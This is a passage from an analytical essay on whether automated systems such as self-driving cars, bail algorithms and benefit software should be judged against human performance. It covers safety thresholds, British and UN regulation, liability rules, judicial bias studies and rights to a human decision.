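The extra 2,400 early victims would include pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part, while many of the people saved would be future road users. Koopman and Widen call this transfer of risk between the two groups ethically controversial in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They add that a future benefit should count for less if it may never arrive. They also cite a German government commission, which concluded in 2017 that a state should license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human driving.

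Woods's own distinction between private and public choices makes this harder for him. Someone who buys a car that drives 20% worse than a person puts everyone nearby at risk, much as Woods's imaginary Alfred does by insisting on driving himself. Learner drivers also endanger others, but they usually have a qualified driver beside them. A supervised test fleet is the nearest equivalent for machines and seems much easier to defend than general sale, although Uber's fatal crash happened with an operator on board.

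### What the public demands

Most people say they want much more than a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require one about 100 times as safe. Woods mentions another study that puts the requirement at 90% safer. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, quotes a similar prediction by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that "being a lot safer than people is not going to be enough".

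Part of the explanation is that most drivers believe they are safer than average. Lobel lists overrating one's own performance among the biases that make people reject automation. Somebody who expects to crash half as often as the average driver will not want a car that is only 10% safer than average. Koopman (2025) hypothesizes that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If so, overconfident drivers will blame the machine for many crashes.

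However, most drivers really can be safer than average, because a few very dangerous ones raise the average risk. Imagine nine careful drivers with a risk of 1 each and a tenth driver who is often drunk and has a risk of 11. The total risk is 20 and the average is 2, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A car that is 10% safer than average has a risk of 1.8. The total falls to 18 if all ten people switch to it and to 10.8 if only the dangerous driver does, but it rises to 27.2 if only the nine careful drivers switch.

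So a careful driver who refuses a car that drives slightly better than the average person may be making a good choice, for other people as well as for himself. This is consistent with Woods's test, but it is a reason against using the average driver as the threshold when nobody knows who will buy the car.

Recent British research found less extreme demands. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety rules for self-driving cars, describes six public workshops that the department commissioned. Participants moderately supported a standard based on "careful and competent" human drivers, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that such drivers are safer than average. The paper also cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. In the same survey, messages about the cars'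 safety features worked better than messages about human error. This finding is a difficulty for Woods, who wants news reports to compare each machine's crash with the crashes that people cause.

Surveys probably overstate how safe a self-driving car must be before people will ride in it, since Waymo has plenty of passengers. They may be a better guide to what people will tolerate from other people's cars. Woods thinks policymakers should resist demands that rest on bias, and on the merits he is right. But a government that ignored such demands entirely could still lose the technology after one shocking crash.

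### What the rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the comparison with humans explicit. It requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with the cars than without them. The first aim excludes Woods's example of a car that is 20% worse, however quickly it might improve. The second is very close to his question about the alternative.

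The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics think any human standard is too low. The Department for Transport's summary of a later call for evidence includes the argument that people expect self-driving cars to meet the stricter standards of railways and airlines.

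The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that a final version would follow in 2027. So as of December 2026, the standard is law, but the principles for applying it are not final.

The draft contains no numerical threshold. The department considered requiring cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a car had met that target. It would check before release that a car behaves as a careful and competent driver would, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The department believes that cars that behave this way will be as safe as such drivers. That is a reasonable working assumption, but a car can drive well in a test and still make mistakes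 that no careful person would make. The government will have to publish a yearly assessment of how the cars perform on the road, which should show whether the assumption holds.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted the regulation and that it would take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Blocking it would require objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries.

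Manufacturers may have a lot of freedom in applying the UN standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which each company would explain how it compares its system with a human driver, and no method would be preferred. Tesla's 2018 figures show how much a company can gain by choosing a convenient baseline. The British draft is stricter here because it calls for human data from comparable places and from sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers.

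The United States had no federal regulation of automated driving as of March 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general federal safety standards, and states set their own rules. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace the state rules with a clearer federal framework. American officials also helped develop a parallel UN text, which requires a company to present a structured argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that this text sets no numerical performance requirements either and would not automatically change American law.

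Britain and the UN regulation therefore compare the machine with a human. Federal law in the United States makes no such comparison and does not require a company to show that its car drives better than a person before selling it, so it is more lenient toward machines than Woods's test.

### Negligence and shifted risk

Koopman and Widen invent examples to show why beating the human average is not enough. In one, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who did that would be negligent, and a good record would be no defence. As they put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". In another, total deaths fall by half, but all the victims are children getting on or off school buses.

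Woods can accept the school bus objection under his exception for unequal harm. On negligence, he could reply that liability for a crash is separate from permission to drive. States punish people who run stop signs but do not ban human driving. If a government withdrew the cars in the first example, human drivers would replace them and kill ten times as many pedestrians.

This reply is convincing only while nobody can fix the fault. Once the manufacturer can correct it with a software update, the alternative to the faulty car is the corrected car, which is clearly better. Woods's question about the alternative then leads to the same conclusion as Koopman and Widen's objection. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving by computers to be "vanishingly small", which is more than anyone expects of people. The stricter standard is fair where one update can correct every car in the fleet, since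 nobody can correct all human drivers at once.

### Beyond cars

In medicine, a machine can often be tested before patients bear much of the risk. Suppose an AI system writes a clinic's prescriptions and a doctor approves each one. The doctor's corrections reveal the system's error rate and prevent most of the harm, so even a system that starts out worse than doctors can improve without putting patients at much risk. Woods's allowance for improvement makes much more sense in medicine than on the road.

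The clinic would still need many cases before it let the system work alone. If the doctor finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If doctors make a serious error in 1% of prescriptions, the system would need to write about 300 prescriptions in a row without a serious error to show that it is no worse.

General-purpose AI is harder to judge in this way because many copies of one system can fail together. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, could make hundreds of cars with the same software fail at once, which human drivers are unlikely to do.

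A company might have 1,000 clerks who each approve one fraudulent payment on 1% of days, independently of one another. They approve ten bad payments on an average day, and almost never more than 25. The company then replaces them with 1,000 copies of an AI model that each approve one fraudulent payment on the same 0.5% of days and make no other mistakes. The average falls to five a day, so the AI is better by that measure. But about twice a year the company makes 1,000 bad payments in one day, which could ruin it even though it easily survived its clerks' mistakes.

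A regulator could handle this case by comparing worst days as well as averages, because clerks have bad days too. For other failures, such as thousands of AI agents at different companies copying one another's mistake within minutes, there may be no human record to compare. Woods's test still allows a comparison between using the agents and not using them, but someone would have to estimate the risk without a human error rate and decide how much risk to accept.

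## What would change in court and in laws that require a human decision?

A machine that passes its deployment threshold will still injure some people, and a court must decide who pays. If a person was driving the car, the court usually applies negligence and asks what a reasonable person would have done. If software was driving, the victim can turn to product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. A design can count as defective if a safer one was feasible, or if the product was less safe than its users could expect.

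JURIST's *A Review of “The Reasonable Robot”* (2020) compares the two rules using the example of a child who darts into the road. A law-abiding driver who can't stop in time probably owes nothing, because a reasonable person couldn't have stopped either. The maker of a self-driving car that hits the child in the same situation might have to pay.

The comparative test suits negligence, which already compares the driver with an imagined human. It is harder to apply to product liability, because a car that injures 80% fewer people than human drivers do can still have a defective design if a cheap software change would have prevented a crash. Woods complains that people judge machines more harshly than humans, but he proposes no liability rule.

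Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that a manufacturer should be liable only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then look at what the machine did, not at how engineers designed it. According to the review *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, the court would ask whether the same act by a human would fall below the standard of a reasonable person.

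Abbott's main argument is about incentives, and a hypothetical example shows when it matters. Suppose a taxi company's human drivers injure 100 people a year, 60 of them through negligence. Each injury costs $100,000, and 60% of the driving software's crashes would count as negligent if a human had caused them. The first column of costs assumes the harshest reading of product liability, in which the company ends up paying for every injury the software causes.

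| Who drives | Injuries | Cost if only humans get the negligence rule | Cost under Abbott's rule | Cost if the company always pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 100 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Software with 30% fewer injuries | 70 | $7.0 million | $4.2 million | $7.0 million |
| Software with 80% fewer injuries | 20 | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |

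With unequal rules, the company saves $1 million a year by keeping human drivers, who injure 30 more people than the software would. Abbott's rule removes that incentive, but 28 of the 70 people injured by the software still get nothing. The rule makes little difference for a car as good as Waymo's, because that car is the cheaper choice under any of these rules.

The last column also holds humans and machines to the same standard, but by asking more of people rather than less of machines. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) suggests that the law might focus less on moral guilt and more on no-fault systems that compensate the injured. If such a system also covered human drivers, the company would choose the software and every victim would receive compensation.

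Abbott argues that once computers are safer than humans, courts should also hold people to a higher standard than the traditional reasonable person. If a computer became the new standard, the driver who hit the darting child would be negligent whenever software could have stopped in time. Until then, his rule excuses some of the crashes that machines are best placed to prevent. A car whose sensors constantly cover every direction might have avoided the child, but its maker would owe nothing because no human could have.

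### How judges treat a driverless taxi

A new rule might not change much if judges apply it unevenly. Woods cites an early version of a survey that Rachlinski and Wistrich later published in full in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They gave short written cases to 967 judges, mostly American, at judicial education conferences. In each case a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

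In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a woman who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. She would recover nothing if she was more at fault than the taxi. In the second, the taxi company had accepted full liability for a different accident, and 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
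| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Average damages | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median damages | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 of 172 | 21 of 167 |

The result on fault is weaker evidence of bias because, as Rachlinski and Wistrich accept, judges might reasonably distinguish a driver's brief lapse from a failure by engineers who had time to test the car. Glare that causes an error in one car's sensors could also do so in every car in the fleet. But the pedestrian had sued over "negligent operation" in both versions, so these judges were already applying something close to Abbott's standard and still expected more of the machine.

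The difference in damages is harder to defend, because the injury was identical and nobody disputed liability. The average award was 29% higher against the self-driving taxi. The medians were equal, so the difference came from the extremes, with fewer awards of zero and somewhat more very large ones against the self-driving taxi. The difference was also concentrated among Republican judges, who awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. Democratic judges awarded an average of $430,000 and $409,000, respectively. About 22% of the judges in this study gave no figure, many because they wanted more information.

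The human baseline also varied with the driver's name. Some judges read that the driver was called Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. Only 43% gave Brad at least half the fault, compared with 60% for Bonnie. The figure for Bonnie was not significantly different from the 67% for the machine.

Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges explain in writing why a self-driving car deserves different treatment. Higher courts could then at least review bad reasons on appeal, though in the pair's earlier research, writing explanations did not make judges rely less on misleading intuitions. Legislators can also openly choose unequal treatment, as Germany did when it legalised automated cars and doubled its maximum liability for deaths and injuries.

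### Risk scores and benefit cuts

Courts also review decisions that governments make with software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to consult the score at sentencing but said it must not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. It reasoned that relying heavily on the score could deny the defendant an individualised sentence.

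*Loomis* gives the software's score the same limited role whether it predicts better or worse than judges do. This limit is also hard to enforce, since a judge need only say that other factors mattered. Woods takes the case as a sign of deep scepticism about algorithms, and he has a point on the narrow question of who will reoffend. But a sentence also reflects what the offender deserves, which a forecast cannot determine.

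Woods returns to this problem in *A Deference Regime for Machines*, which Krieger describes as forthcoming. One of his cases comes from Arkansas, where a state welfare agency replaced its caseworkers with an algorithm. Many people's health care benefits fell, and they asked a court to override the results. Woods observes that courts have spent centuries working out how far to defer to other decision-makers in administrative, corporate and contract law. He suggests that algorithms raise the same kind of problem.

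The analogy is promising, but deferring to a decision-maker differs from measuring its performance. Courts often defer to an agency because it has expertise and followed a proper procedure, or to company directors because they had no conflict of interest. Neither reason requires proof that the agency or the board decides better than anyone else. Under the comparative test, the Arkansas court would want to know how often the algorithm and the caseworkers each gave people the right benefits. The court couldn't tell this from the number of people who lost benefits, because the caseworkers may have been too generous or too strict. Even if the software does well on average, a patient whose benefits it cut by mistake still needs someone with the power to correct the mistake.

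### Does a person improve the machine's decisions?

Woods thinks adding a human to a machine can make decisions worse, so he sometimes ranks the combination below a human alone. For bail he relies on Megan Stevenson, who found that most judges ignored or overruled the risk scores they received. If the scores were better than the judges, ignoring them wasted that advantage. But a judge who ignores a score should decide about as well as a judge who never had one, so this finding implies that the combination does about as well as a human alone, not worse. Stevenson does warn that judges may ignore a score when it is right and trust it when it is wrong, which could make their decisions worse.

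How bad would the judges have to be? Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 bail decisions right and a judge alone gets 80 right.

| What the judge does with the algorithm's decisions | Right decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Approves all of them | 90 |
| Reverses 10, of which 8 were wrong | 96 |
| Reverses 10, of which 4 were wrong | 88 |
| Reverses 20, of which 4 were wrong | 78 |

When an algorithm alone does better than a judge alone, a judge who uses the algorithm does worse than one without it only by overriding it often and badly. Even a judge who approves every recommendation without checking it does better than a judge without the algorithm.

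Woods's driving example gets a different result because it compares two different machines, a fully autonomous car that needs no driver and a weaker, partly autonomous one that depends on a driver. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a report that a driver may need as long as 40 seconds to take over after a warning. That delay is a good reason to avoid partly autonomous cars, but it has little bearing on a judge with a risk score. Woods also uses aviation as an example, but it counts against the ranking. He blames the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, partly on the mix of automation and human control, yet pilots and automation also work together on the airliners he calls safer than ever.

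Other evidence, including the Swedish breast screening trial, favours a human working with a machine over a human alone. Lobel cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools helped child abuse caseworkers and reduced the risk of invasive investigations.

It is unusually hard to find out how well a machine would decide bail alone, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. This affects the evidence Woods cites that algorithms could jail many fewer people without making the public less safe. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss their court dates. An algorithm would also release 70, including 60 of the same people, of whom 9 missed court. The judge jailed the other ten, so anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 19, which could be better or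 worse than the judge's 14. A court could randomly choose which judges see the algorithm's scores, but that would only show whether the scores help judges, not how the algorithm would do by itself.

European law requires human involvement even without such evidence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, specifically authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Lobel objects that the Act provides no way to compare a system's risks with those of the human process it would replace.

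The best-decider rule is a bigger threat to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. Article 22 comes close to a right to a human decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides better. The AI Act requires effective oversight, which might in some cases mean monitoring the whole system and being able to stop it, rather than approving every decision. A person who second-guesses individual decisions may lower average accuracy, but one who notices that a thousand copies of a program have started making the same mistake could prevent a disaster. Woods plays down the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. One override like that could outweigh a very large number of bad ones, so average accuracy is a poor guide in such cases.

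Some rules already require a machine, rather than a person, to be in control. Lobel points out that airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks. Lobel agrees with the veto, partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe. The bill's supporters also wanted to protect the state's 60,000 truckers, but she argues that lawmakers should deal with lost jobs separately from safety.

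Liability may give companies a bad reason to keep a human supervisor. Rachlinski and Wistrich review experiments in which a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes. People tend to blame the machine less than the human, so a company could benefit from a supervisor who takes the blame, even if that person prevents few crashes.

### A right to a human decision, or to a better one?

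Measuring performance matters less if people have a right to a human decision regardless of the results. The law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) reports that Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, describes this as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

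Lobel goes further than this and wants people to have a right to demand automation where it outperforms humans, and institutions to have a duty to provide it. In some cases, she would have the law forbid human intervention. Her best example is probably the clearing of criminal records. Some laws let people clear their records but leave the work to them, and Colleen Chien has proposed that the state do it automatically. Without the software, often no decision is made at all, so even a mediocre program could help.

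A duty to automate is stricter than Woods's switched default, which lets anyone make the case for a human. It also needs stronger evidence, since it can remove the human decisions against which machines are compared. If no judge has decided bail for ten years, nobody can easily check whether judges would now do better.

Some people defend human judgment on grounds other than accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that only humans should judge because only humans can be defendants, and they would keep people involved even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate. Others argue that treating a person in a wholly computational way reduces that person's dignity. Evidence that algorithms perform better cannot refute these arguments, but it does show what courts would give up by following them. If an algorithm could keep the public equally safe while jailing far fewer people,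 insisting on a human judge would leave some defendants in jail for the sake of their own dignity, which few of them would want. The case for a human judge is stronger at sentencing, where the judge condemns the offender on behalf of a community whose members could have been defendants themselves.

Another defence is that people deserve an explanation that gives the actual reasons for a decision. Modern machine learning makes this difficult. Woods answers that judges often give no reasons or misleading ones. Cox argues that even honest judges cannot generally meet this demand when they are unsure what they ought to do. She calls this normative uncertainty, and it can remain after a judge knows all the facts.

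In a hypothetical eviction case, a judge thinks it 60% likely that the eviction is right and 40% likely that it is a grave injustice. Wrongly refusing it would do 1 unit of harm, and wrongly granting it would do 10. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from refusing and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from granting, so the judge can rationally refuse the eviction while believing it is probably right. The written opinion will most likely give the arguments against eviction and leave out the odds.

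Cox uses the same uncertainty against those who want a better decision. They assume that somebody knows what "better" means, or that it is enough to pick an objective and build it into the machine. An engineer who picked the likelier view in the eviction case would build software that grants every such eviction, however grave the possible injustice. And if two outcomes were equally good on the likelier view but one was much better on the other view, the software could choose the worse one, because it would ignore the other view.

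Woods partly anticipates this objection when he says that officials who cannot state their goal should not use an algorithm. But Cox's objection remains, because an official can state a clear goal and still doubt that it is the right one. If Woods's advice covers that doubt too, it rules out algorithms for much of what courts do, including many of the bail decisions he wants to automate. The objection matters much less for driving, where nearly everyone wants fewer deaths and injuries. It also depends on how engineers build the machine, since software could in principle weigh several views of what is right, although someone would still have to decide how much weight each view gets.

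Courts could instead use the machine only for the factual part of the question. An algorithm would estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, and a judge would decide how high that chance must be to justify jail. This is close to what *Loomis* allows, and the need for someone to set that threshold is a better reason to keep the judge than suspicion of software. To stop judges from ignoring good forecasts, a legislature could require them to accept the estimate unless they have evidence that it is wrong.
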